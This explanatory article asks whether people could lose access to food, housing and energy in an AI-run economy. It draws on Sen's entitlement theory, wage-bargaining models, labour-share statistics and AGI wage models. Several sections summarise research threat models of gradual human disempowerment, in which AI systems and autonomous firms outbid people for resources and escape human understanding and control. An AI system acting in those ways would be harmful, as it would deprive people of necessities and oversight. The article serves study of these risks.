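# Could people lose access to the resources they need in an economy run by AI?

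## What does it mean to lose access to resources?

A person has access to a resource when they can obtain it in practice, by paying for it, owning it or holding a right to it that someone will enforce. The resources that matter most are the necessities of life: food, water, shelter, energy and basic health care. National income and the size of a harvest are totals, so they can rise while some people's access to necessities falls, as researchers who study famine have long known. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that an economy in which machines do most of the work could become very rich and still leave most people unable to obtain what they need.

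People can go hungry in a country with plenty of food if their wages are too low to buy it. The English economist David Ricardo made this argument in a speech that he wrote for Parliament in 1822 but never delivered. Another member had doubted reports of hunger in Ireland because Irish farmers were complaining that they had too much food to sell. Ricardo replied that Irish wages followed the price of potatoes. Grain cost far more, so if the potato crop failed, labourers could not afford grain however much the country held, and there could be "a glut of corn, and a starving people". The economist Amartya Sen quotes the speech in his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements* as an early statement of his own view that the supply of food is distinct from people's ability to obtain it.

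### Entitlement

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, turned that view into a general method. Whether people starve depends on whether they can obtain food, which can't be determined from the food supply alone. Sen uses the term "entitlement" for the combinations of goods that a person can lawfully obtain with what they own, what they earn and what others are obliged to give them. Charity aside, a person starves when none of these combinations includes enough food.

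In *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, Osmani (1993) explains that two things determine the size of a person's entitlement set. One is the person's endowment, which is all the resources they legally hold, including land, tools, skills, the ability to work and citizenship of a state that pays benefits. The other is the terms on which they can turn that endowment into goods, such as how much a field yields, how much food a day's wage buys and how much the state pays to someone without a job. Entitlement can shrink only if the endowment or the terms get worse. Osmani points out that this is true by definition and doesn't explain why any particular famine happened. It helps an investigator decide where to look, but they must still find out what changed wages, prices or rights.

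"Entitlement" is also purely descriptive here. It means what a person can obtain under the rules in force, so someone with a tiny entitlement may still have a strong moral claim to more. An unemployment benefit counts as part of a person's entitlement, but charity does not, because nobody can enforce a claim to it.

A person's risk of losing access to food depends largely on how they get it. A peasant who farms their own land can eat the crop whatever happens in the market. Sen calls this "trade-independent security" and notes that standard models of a whole market economy typically assume everybody has it. Most people in modern societies don't have it. A wage labourer can eat only if they can sell their labour and buy food, and even a factory owner depends on exchange unless they keep a large stock of food. Sen thought the most exposed societies were those where a large class of wage workers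 had appeared before any social security system.

People who must trade for what they need can also lose access to it when others get richer. If some groups earn more and buy more food while the supply stays the same, the price rises, and people whose incomes have not kept up can afford less. Economic growth can therefore cause the loss, as Sen argued it did in the Bengal famine of 1943, which took place during a wartime boom.

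### Three ways to lose access

In the 1985 lecture, Sen separates a person's "pull", their means of buying food, from the "response" of suppliers. Entitlement also rests on legal rights, so a person can lose access to a necessity in three ways: they can lose the means to buy it, suppliers can stop providing it, or they can lose their legal rights to it.

- **Income fails to cover the price.** The price may rise, as when richer tenants bid up rents. Income may also fall while prices stay where they were, as when a worker loses their job.
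- **Nobody supplies the good to people any longer.** A household may have money for electricity and live where no company will connect homes. Sen's examples are an absence of supply and traders who corner the market.
- **Someone removes or ignores a legal right.** A government may abolish a pension, or a company may take land that villagers held by custom and find that no court will stop it.

Sen's framework accounts well for the removal of a right, which it treats as the loss of an endowment or of a transfer the person could previously claim. It works less well when a person still has a right but others ignore it. Sen lists looting among its limits because the framework assumes that people obey the law.

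These three kinds of loss call for different remedies. Money helps a person whose income is too low, if traders respond by bringing in goods. It does little for a person whom nobody will supply. A person who has lost a right may need a court or a vote more than money or goods.

### The affordability ratio

Sen gives a simple formula for people who live by selling one thing. The most food they can obtain equals the quantity they sell, multiplied by its price and divided by the price of food. A labourer who sells 200 days of work at 5 a day, when grain costs 2 a kilogram, can obtain at most 500 kilograms. The same idea extends to all of a person's income and all of their necessities:

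affordability ratio = income ÷ cost of necessities

Income here includes wages, returns on property and public benefits. At a ratio of 1, a person has just enough income to pay for their necessities, and below 1 they cannot pay for all of them.

Suppose a person has an income of 30,000 and their necessities cost 15,000, a ratio of 2. Their income then doubles to 60,000, while the cost of the same necessities rises fivefold to 75,000. The ratio is now 0.8. This person has twice the income but can no longer pay for food, housing and energy together. Total output is not part of the calculation, so the result is the same whether the economy has stagnated or grown tenfold.

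More generally, the new ratio equals the old one multiplied by the factor by which income grows and divided by the factor by which costs grow. Someone who starts at 2 stays at or above 1 as long as the cost factor is no more than twice the income factor. In the example, the ratio would have fallen to exactly 1 if costs had quadrupled. The ratio also falls to 0.8 if necessities still cost 15,000 and income drops to 12,000, so stable prices don't prove that people are safe. Sen warned that food prices may hardly move in a famine that begins with falling incomes.

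Averages can hide a loss of access to resources. Suppose 100 people each receive 30,000 and need 15,000 for necessities. After some change in the economy, 10 of them receive 700,000 each and the other 90 receive 12,000 each. Total income has risen from 3 million to about 8.1 million, and the average ratio of income to necessities is now more than 5, but 90 of the 100 people cannot cover their necessities.

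The ratio measures the first way of losing access but can miss the other two. A person with a ratio of 3 still goes without water if nobody will supply it. The ratio can also understate the access of someone who grows their own food or receives free health care, unless the calculation counts these things. No exact line separates necessities from other goods. Sen concedes that even minimum nutritional requirements are somewhat arbitrary, but he sees no reason to reject a useful concept because it is vague.

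### How AI might cut the link between markets and people

Pay for work is the largest part of most people's income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from this fact and argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power.

The economic part of the argument begins with why markets supply what people want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. These are shares of the same output, counted first as purchases and then as earnings. Kulveit and colleagues take them as a sign that the economy is mainly people producing things for other people. In a market, a shopper can reliably buy coffee only because farmers, hauliers and baristas each gain by providing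 it, and because the shopper has money, mostly from being able to do useful work too.

AI could weaken both halves of this arrangement. If machines replace human labour, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and households can spend less unless they have another source of income. Firms and consumers may also let AI make more of their choices, including whom to hire, where to invest, which supplier to use and what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push in this direction. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not, because its rival can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also comply with minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few equivalent requirements apply to using AI. People who expect machines to take over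 a task also have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

The paper then describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well supplied but control a shrinking share of the economy. Labour's share of national income gradually falls towards zero, and people live from capital, redistribution or a basic income while more and more economic activity serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

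Sen drew a similar distinction between inequality and poverty. He held that poverty has a core that does not depend on comparison with others, so people who go hungry are poor whatever their neighbours have. A smaller share means less influence, and Kulveit and colleagues regard that loss as enormous, but it does not by itself make anyone hungry.

### When a smaller share becomes an absolute loss

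Suppose that spending by people falls from 70 per cent of the economy to 7 per cent, while the economy grows to 20 times its former size. People then spend twice as much as before, since 7 per cent of 20 is 1.4 and the starting figure was 0.7. They are better off if the cost of necessities has risen by half, but if it has risen fivefold, they are in the position of the person whose ratio fell from 2 to 0.8. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute only if there is a further cause, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several.

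They first suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The prices of these inputs could rise even as the economy produced more goods overall. Necessities would then become more expensive too, because homes stand on land and farms use energy. Owners would also have reason to move scarce inputs away from human uses wherever AI could earn more from them. In the terms used above, people would lose access because their income didn't cover the price. This would happen only if the inputs were truly scarce and supply did not catch up with demand.

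The economy might also stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains on which people depend. Producers could shift from resource-intensive goods for people to more profitable activities for AI, so that some necessities became more expensive and then unavailable in practice. A fall in people's share of the economy would not be enough to cause this. Sellers today serve many small groups of customers because those customers cover the cost of serving them, and a group whose spending has doubled should still be worth serving even if the rest of the economy has grown far more. Neglect becomes plausible where people can no longer cover the fixed cost of a large system such as a power grid, or where the system uses inputs for which someone else will pay more.

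Kulveit and colleagues add that people might lose the ability to take part in economic decisions at all. Markets could move too fast for them, and the economy could become too complicated for anyone to understand or regulate. If bread then became too expensive or a supply chain began to fail, people might no longer be able to fix the problem, even if their exclusion hadn't caused it.

Many other things might become very cheap in the same economy, including entertainment in virtual worlds, which the paper mentions. If machines can think cheaply, anything that consists mostly of thought would also cost less. Such goods may improve people's lives a good deal, but they affect the affordability ratio only if the savings reach food, housing, energy, water or health care. An official price index that mixes necessities with entertainment could stay flat while the ratio fell.

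All of this is argument, not measurement. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI "might" outcompete people and that markets "might" stop producing certain goods, and they give no probabilities for either. Their graph of wages that first grow and then collapse comes from a simplified model of one possible future. A later version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its title labels it a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. The figures for consumption and labour show how much the present economy depends on human work, but not what would happen without it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about governments, which have also depended on their citizens' labour and taxes.

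### An earlier version of the argument

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put forward a starker form of its economic claim five years earlier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists "economic displacement of humans" among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. It defines this as a situation in which most people have no power to bid for the preservation of the human species, because AI systems have mostly displaced them from the economy.

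Critch and Krueger write that many people would find it bleak if machines came to do most of the trading and consuming, but that this would not yet threaten human survival. The threat would arise if autonomous corporations, meaning firms that run without people, replaced human institutions and spread into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Some combination of these firms might then be able to sustain and expand an economy with no human participation. In that case, the firms would no longer need anything that people could withhold. Critch and Krueger credit a version of this idea to a 1951 text by Alan Turing.

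In Critch and Krueger's account, a machine economy could harm people by outbidding them for resources, but also by using up resources or emitting waste. They present the scenario as something to prevent and say expressly that they are not predicting it. They add that people could survive such an economy if its leading firms coordinated to provide, or at least allow, social assistance and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

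Support of that kind already exists on a smaller scale. In 1981, when unemployment was high in Britain and America, Sen argued that social security, rather than the countries' average wealth, was preventing widespread starvation there. Unemployed people could eat because they were entitled to state support even when no employer wanted their labour.

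## How does automation weaken workers' bargaining power?

Most people pay for necessities with their wages, which depend partly on their bargaining power. Workers' bargaining power is their ability to get better terms because their employer would lose something if they left, and it grows with the size of that loss. When a machine can do a worker's job, the employer would lose less if the worker left, so the machine can lower the wage even if the employer never installs it.

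### How a wage bargain works

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day. If they left, they could get 40 a day from another job or unemployment benefit, while the employer would get nothing because the job would stand empty. These amounts are the two sides' fallbacks. Together they get 100 with a deal and 40 without one, so the deal adds 60, which economists call the surplus. If they split the surplus equally, the worker is paid 70, which is their fallback of 40 plus half of the 60, and the employer keeps 30.

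Now suppose a machine could produce the same goods at a cost of 60 a day. The employer could use it and keep 40, so their fallback rises from 0 to 40. The two sides could now get 80 between them without a deal, so the surplus shrinks to 20 and the worker's wage falls to 50. The employer has no reason to install the machine, because the worker now costs less.

| Cost of the machine | Employer's fallback | Surplus | Wage | Employer keeps |
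|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Below 40 | More than 60 | None | Worker replaced | More than 60 |

Below 40, the employer gains more from the machine than from any wage that the worker would accept. Above that point, as long as the machine costs less than the goods are worth, the wage follows a formula:

wage = worker's fallback + worker's share of the surplus × (cost of the machine − worker's fallback)

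When a machine can replace the worker, the wage in this model does not depend on the value of the goods. Suppose that value doubles from 100 to 200. With no machine available, the wage would rise from 70 to 120. With a machine that makes the same goods for 60, the wage stays at 50 and the employer keeps the whole gain. In this model, higher productivity raises pay only if the worker contributes something that the machine cannot.

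If wages fall far enough, a worker can lose access to necessities without losing their job. If necessities cost 45 a day, the affordability ratio (the daily wage divided by that cost) is about 1.6 at a wage of 70, 1.1 at 50 and 0.94 at 42.5. Below 1, the wage no longer covers necessities, but the unemployment rate would not change because the worker is still employed.

Automation can also lower a worker's fallback, which is the income they could get without this job. If other employers can use the same machine, they will pay less too. When the machine costs 45, a worker whose fallback drops from 40 to 30 earns 37.5, halfway between the fallback and the machine's cost. Competition for workers raises the fallback, so someone with an offer of 55 elsewhere would earn 57.5 when the machine costs 60. Public benefits raise it as well. Strikes give workers power by stopping production, so machines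 that keep a plant running make strikes less effective.

The example assumes that a machine can perfectly replace the worker at once. Real machines take time to install and often do only part of a job, which limits the employer's threat to replace the worker. Automating part of a job can also make the rest of it more valuable.

### Does the threat alone hold down pay?

If the model is right, pay should be lower in jobs that employers could automate, whether or not they have done so. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, using an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. He found that the threat of automation lowered wages and reduced the extra pay for experience. The paper is unpublished, and occupations that are easy to automate may have weak wage growth for other reasons.

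Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger, and the formula gives the same result. If a strong union wins three quarters of the surplus, a machine costing 60 cuts the wage by 30, from 85 to 55. Under an equal split, the same machine cuts the wage by 20, although the union's members still earn more than workers with an equal split.

German evidence suggests the opposite. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro their work brings in. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, where workers also had trouble moving to jobs elsewhere, he found that employers gained power over workers in routine jobs where local industry was more exposed to robots. This does not directly contradict Arnoud's result, because Arnoud measured wages, while Byambasuren measured the gap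 between what workers contribute and what they receive. Besides claiming a share of the surplus, unions may also worsen the employer's fallback if they can restrict dismissals or delay a machine's introduction.

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2021) builds the threat of automation into a model of booms and recessions. Each quarter, an employer with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the employer uses a machine. Otherwise, the employer advertises for a worker. An unfilled job therefore has some value to the employer, who may be able to automate it later. This strengthens the employer's position in wage talks, in which worker and employer split the surplus equally.

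In a boom, workers are hard to find, which should push wages up quickly, but automation also becomes more attractive, which holds wages back. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018 on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. The number of vacancies per unemployed person was about 37 times as volatile as real wages. When they removed automation from the model, the ratio fell to about 9.

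That comparison depends heavily on how the model is built. Removing the threat reduced the ratio by roughly 75 per cent in the 2021 version of the paper, but by only 36 per cent in the 2023 draft of a revised version, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024 as *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. Leduc and Liu also compared 15 US industries between 2001 and 2019. When computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more in industries with more work to automate. This supports the part of the model in which the option to automate encourages employers to create jobs, some of which go to people. It is weaker evidence about pay. The research as a whole explains why wages respond so little in booms, but it does not measure how much income automation has moved from workers to owners over the long run.

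### What happens when employers do automate?

In the bargaining example, the worker keeps the job by accepting 50. Many wages can't fall like that because a union contract, a licensing rule or a company's pay policy fixes them. Suppose the wage stays at 70 and the machine costs 60. The employer saves 10 by installing it, and the worker moves to another job, where they produce and earn 40. The employer's profit rises from 30 to 40, but the worker loses 30. Their combined income falls from 100 to 80 because the machine costs 60, while the worker it replaces produces only 40 elsewhere.

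In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation has reduced wage premiums on a large scale in the United States. A wage premium, which they call a "rent", is pay above what the same worker could earn elsewhere, excluding extra pay for rare skills or unpleasant work. Employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high premiums because those jobs cost the most to fill. Workers who lose these jobs then have to take worse-paid ones.

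In the simplest version of their model, where displaced workers do not compete with other groups, the percentage change in a group's average pay is:

(output growth − share of the group's work automated) ÷ λ − share automated × premium of the lost jobs

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another, and the premium is how far pay in the lost jobs exceeded the group's average. Suppose output grows by 1 per cent, machines take over 5 per cent of the group's work, λ is 0.5 and the lost jobs paid 35 per cent above average. The group's pay then falls by 8 per cent because demand for its work has dropped, and by another 1.75 per cent because the lost jobs paid more than average. Pay would rise by 2 per cent for a group that lost no work to machines.

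Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the theory on US data from 1980 to 2016. According to MIT, Acemoglu's university, the analysis covers 49 industries and 500 groups of workers, defined by education, gender, age and ethnic background. Within the groups most exposed to automation, pay suffered most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. That fits a loss of jobs that paid a premium, since the lowest-paid workers had no premium to lose. The researchers also estimated which jobs paid a premium, using measures such as how rarely people quit them and how much pay people lost after a layoff. Exposed groups had moved out of these jobs faster than other groups.

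The jobs that workers lost to automation had paid an average premium of about 35 per cent over what those workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that effect to the loss of this premium. The cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but the loss of these higher-paying jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of the gain.

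These last figures depend on the model's assumptions that premiums stay fixed when firms automate and that displaced workers find other jobs. If workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, as in the first example, automation would waste less output, though workers would still lose income. The data also end in 2016, so they cover industrial robots and office software but not the AI systems of the 2020s.

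In a 2020 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labour markets whose industries had adopted industrial robots to different degrees between 1990 and 2007. Leduc and Liu report that, in this study, robots reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.4 percentage points and average wages by 0.8 per cent, relative to areas without exposure to robots. MIT News puts the national effect at 3.3 jobs lost for each new robot between 1993 and 2007.

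Looking only at firms that adopt robots can be misleading. According to MIT News, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that French firms that were quick to adopt robots between 2010 and 2015 hired more people, but their competitors cut so many jobs that total employment fell. Graetz and Michaels found more favourable results across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, where robots raised both productivity and wages, although wages rose by much less.

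Automation can also raise pay in the jobs it changes. Computers took over many bookkeeping tasks between 1980 and 2018, and a third of bookkeeping and accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. Yet the real hourly pay of the remaining clerks rose by nearly 40 per cent, according to research by David Autor and Neil Thompson described by MIT Sloan. Computers had taken over the simpler tasks, and fewer people were qualified for the rest. The remaining clerks had bargaining power because employers still needed them for work that no machine could do. This did not help the clerks whose jobs had disappeared.

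Lower wages might slow automation, since employers save less by replacing lower-paid workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes this effect and still finds that competing firms automate more than they would if they coordinated. When the wages of those who keep their jobs fall close to the cost of AI, workers as a group have much less to spend. Lower pay may therefore slow layoffs, but it does not protect people's ability to buy necessities.

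### The falling labour share

If workers across the economy have lost bargaining power, their share of national income should have fallen, as it has in the United States. Workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary estimate covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, so it isn't comparable with estimates for the whole economy.

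In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported a lower figure, 52.8 per cent for the second quarter. It has since revised the data back to 2021, so 53.0 per cent is now the record low. The difference between 52.8 and 53.0 per cent therefore does not show a recovery. In the revised series, published by FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, a fall of just under one percentage point.

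The share has fallen much more over the longer term, from an average of 62.4 per cent in the 1980s to 55.5 per cent between 2020 and mid-2026, according to Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global before the revision. Scheid attributes the latest fall partly to AI, but economists were already trying to explain the decline in 2013, so AI cannot account for most of it.

Pay can also rise while workers' share of output falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Average pay growing more slowly than output fits relative disempowerment, though an average can't show whether low-paid workers could still cover their rent and food.

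*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that more automation would raise average wages. It argues that extra machinery makes each worker more productive but reduces labour's share of output. Up to a point, workers gain more from the larger output than they lose from the smaller share. Using data from twelve industrialised countries, the paper estimates that they have not yet reached that point. It assumes competitive markets, which leaves out the bargaining described above, and it accepts that wages could fall in some sectors and inequality could rise.

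Economists disagree about how much of the decline in the labour share comes from weaker bargaining power. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *Declining worker power and American economic performance*, think it is the main cause. They point to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and pressure from shareholders to cut labour costs. In a summary republished by ING, they report that the labour share fell more in industries where workers lost more of their wage premium, and that these losses explained the falls much better than the growing dominance of large firms did. The comparison is somewhat biased towards their view, because wage premiums are part of the labour share. They also did not examine automation's role in removing the premiums.

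In the best-known rival explanation, Autor and colleagues (2020) argue that sales have moved towards dominant, very productive "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller part of their revenue in wages. This shift can lower the national labour share even if no firm cuts pay. Stansbury and Summers reply that much of the decline happened in manufacturing, where foreign competition makes a large rise in monopoly power unlikely.

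Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) studied 59 countries and attributed about half of the decline in labour's share of income to cheaper investment goods, such as machinery, which encouraged firms to use more capital and less labour. For the United States, Elsby and colleagues (2013) put more weight on trade, because firms had moved the most labour-intensive parts of production abroad. They also traced about a third of the published US decline to the way statisticians estimate the labour income of self-employed people, whose earnings combine pay for work with a return on property.

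Several of these causes could lower labour's share by weakening workers' bargaining power. An employer who can move a factory abroad or buy a machine has a better fallback if negotiations fail. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* that technology, trade and concentration all lower labour's share mainly by making it more costly for workers to lose their jobs. If they are right, researchers cannot treat technology and worker power as separate causes and simply add up their effects. The decline in labour's share is consistent with automation weakening workers' bargaining power, but does not prove that it has.

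### What is known about AI and jobs?

Generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022, and its effects on work are harder to identify than those of robots. The clearest early warning came from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to peers in less exposed occupations. The gap remained after they allowed for shocks to whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall, and the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace tasks instead of helping people do them.

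Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that pay changed much less than employment. This looks more like the fixed-wage case, in which employers stop filling a job, than like a threat that forces workers to accept lower pay. However, employers may have cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies ended a hiring boom at about the same time.

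Studies of broader groups found little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) examined how quickly the mix of US occupations was changing and found no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Neither result rules out a loss among young Americans in a few occupations, which would barely change a national average and might not occur in Denmark.

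Total hours worked in US businesses outside farming rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.3 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI, other investment or an ordinary economic upswing could explain why output grew faster than hours. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but no faster than its average since 1947.

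None of these figures measures how the availability of AI affects wage negotiations. Job counts would miss a worker who stays and accepts a smaller raise. Comparing workplaces that use AI with those that don't could also miss the effect, since employers in both can threaten to automate. The best evidence for that threat still comes from earlier technologies, which left displaced workers with other jobs to turn to. If machines could do those jobs too, workers could no longer fall back on a wage from another employer unless they could still compete with the machines on cost.

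## Would wages still cover necessities if machines could do all work?

People could probably still find paid work even if machines did every job better. Economists infer this from comparative advantage, which explains why rich and poor countries both gain from trade. But wages might not cover food and rent. That would depend on how cheaply machines could do the same work, and on whether people had to compete with them for land, energy and materials.

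### Why there would still be work

Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages of code or treat 10 patients in an hour, while a person can write one page or treat one patient. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten pages of code for each patient it treats, while the person gives up only one. Economists call what a producer gives up an opportunity cost. The producer with the lowest opportunity cost for a task has a comparative advantage in it, so the person here has a comparative advantage in treating patients.

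If the AI's owner gives the person five pages of code for each patient, both gain. The person gets five pages for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up five pages instead of ten. Both would gain at any rate between one and ten pages. Unless the AI is better at everything in exactly the same proportion, its owner will gain by leaving some task to the person.

The person can be sure only that trade will leave them no worse off than working alone. In this example, working alone produces one page of code an hour, which might not buy a meal. It also takes land, tools and energy, and a person who loses these to higher bidders would produce even less. Wages can therefore be very low even when people have a comparative advantage, as Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He points out that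 anyone can find a job if they will accept a low enough wage.

### Could limited compute keep wages high?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) thinks that people could still have plentiful, well-paid jobs. In his example, an investor who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because his hours are limited and he earns more by spending them on deals. AI is similarly limited by compute, the computing capacity it runs on. Compute will always be finite, and people don't need any of it to work.

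Smith gives an example in which an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI provides it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor gets the job. Smith expects people in a very rich society to pay generously for such work. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would not hesitate to spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

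Many of Smith's readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that more AI would make society richer, which would create more valuable uses for AI and so raise the opportunity cost of using it for less valuable jobs. He therefore thought people would keep a comparative advantage no matter how much compute there was.

Smith accepts that AI could outcompete people for inputs that both need. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but they needed urban land and human care, which had become more valuable in other uses. People could likewise be priced out of energy if AI's owners could keep turning more of it into compute. Smith thinks this is unlikely for now because chip factories limit compute more than energy does. Their cost has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted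 the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need.

### A wage capped by the price of compute

Smith's argument doesn't establish how high the wage would be. Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the studies of automation and pay, answers this with a model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He assumes that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. AGI makes full automation possible, but some jobs might take so much compute that nobody would bother to automate them.

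Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so the economy cannot keep expanding unless the amount of this work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

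In the model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. If only people did an essential job, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. Owners of compute would then gain by moving some of it to that job. Supplementary jobs may stay entirely human, because compute has better uses elsewhere. Smith's reasoning therefore holds for these jobs, but they don't escape the limit that Restrepo finds for all wages:

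highest possible wage = compute needed to do the worker's job × price of compute

Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit costs $3. No employer would pay the nurse more than $30 an hour, because compute could do the same work for that price. If the price of compute falls to $1 a unit, the limit falls to $10. If the nurse needs $15 an hour to cover necessities, her affordability ratio would fall from 2 to 0.67. This limit is like the machine's cost in the earlier bargaining example, except that it applies to every job the nurse might move to.

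Restrepo disagrees with Smith about what happens as compute becomes abundant. In his model, once machines can do all bottleneck work, doubling compute roughly doubles output, so each extra unit adds about as much as the last. The price of compute settles at a constant level above zero, and wages stop rising while the economy continues to grow. The result is more hopeful if AI also does scientific research. Each unit of compute then becomes more productive over time, and wages rise too, though more slowly than output.

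Labour's share of income tends to zero in both versions. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. On those figures, the brains of 8 billion people have at least 80,000 times the computing capacity of all computers. He also cites an estimate that computers could one day perform 10^54 operations a second, which would make the capacity of all human brains a negligible part of the total. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of compute, which is the most extreme form of relative disempowerment.

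### The zone without AI

Restrepo goes further and argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before it. If it did, they could set up a zone without AI and live as they had before.

Suppose workers each produced and earned 100 a day before AGI, and AGI then cut the wage to 80. In a competitive economy, a worker's wage equals what they add to output, so moving ten workers into the zone would reduce the AI economy's output by 800 a day. The ten would produce 1,000 a day in the zone using the old methods, so total output would rise by 200. But a competitive economy already produces as much as possible, so no such gain can exist. The wage therefore cannot have fallen below 100.

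The proof covers total wages, so pay in particular occupations can still fall. Restrepo finds that when new AI methods arrive suddenly and compute is plentiful, pay for a skill drops as soon as machines can do the last task that required it. Even total wages can fall for a time in this kind of transition, though never below their level before AGI.

The argument also requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that "the logic breaks down" if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. For example, ten workers who want to farm as before need a field, and someone may offer more for that field as the site of a data centre. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy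 as well as labour, and they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does.

Restrepo argues that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit how much workers could lose. Even if it did not, he adds, the combined income from labour, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. This second point follows if the zone keeps its land. If ten workers and their field could produce 1,000 a day by the old methods, the AI economy must pay at least 1,000 a day for the workers and the field combined.

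Restrepo adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but although everyone owns their own labour, many people own no land. A tenant gains nothing when higher rents raise the combined total, and the zone argument does not help a tenant whose wage has fallen.

### What a fixed supply of land does to wages

Barnett considers a scarcity that Restrepo's proof leaves out, that of railways, factories and other equipment. He treats AGI systems as extra workers, whose numbers can grow as fast as people can build the hardware to run them. If equipment grows more slowly, each worker has less to work with and adds less to output, so the wage falls. Barnett considers this possible but not certain, since AGI could also speed up construction and invention.

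His long-run argument concerns inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land. If the world's workers, machines and land all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same. But the amount of land is fixed, so as workers and machines multiply, output grows more slowly than the number of workers, and wages fall.

A standard textbook formula shows how large the effect could be:

Y = A·L^0.6·K^0.3·W^0.1

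Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (both human and AGI), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. Each exponent is also that input's share of income, so labour as a whole earns 60 per cent of output, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.6·Y/L. The rent on a plot is 0.1·Y/W.

Suppose that AGI increases both labour and capital 100-fold while the number of people and the amount of land stay the same. Output then rises by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63. Labour's share of output is split among 100 times as many workers, counting AI workers, so the wage falls to 63% of its old level. The rent on each plot rises 63-fold because the amount of land hasn't changed.

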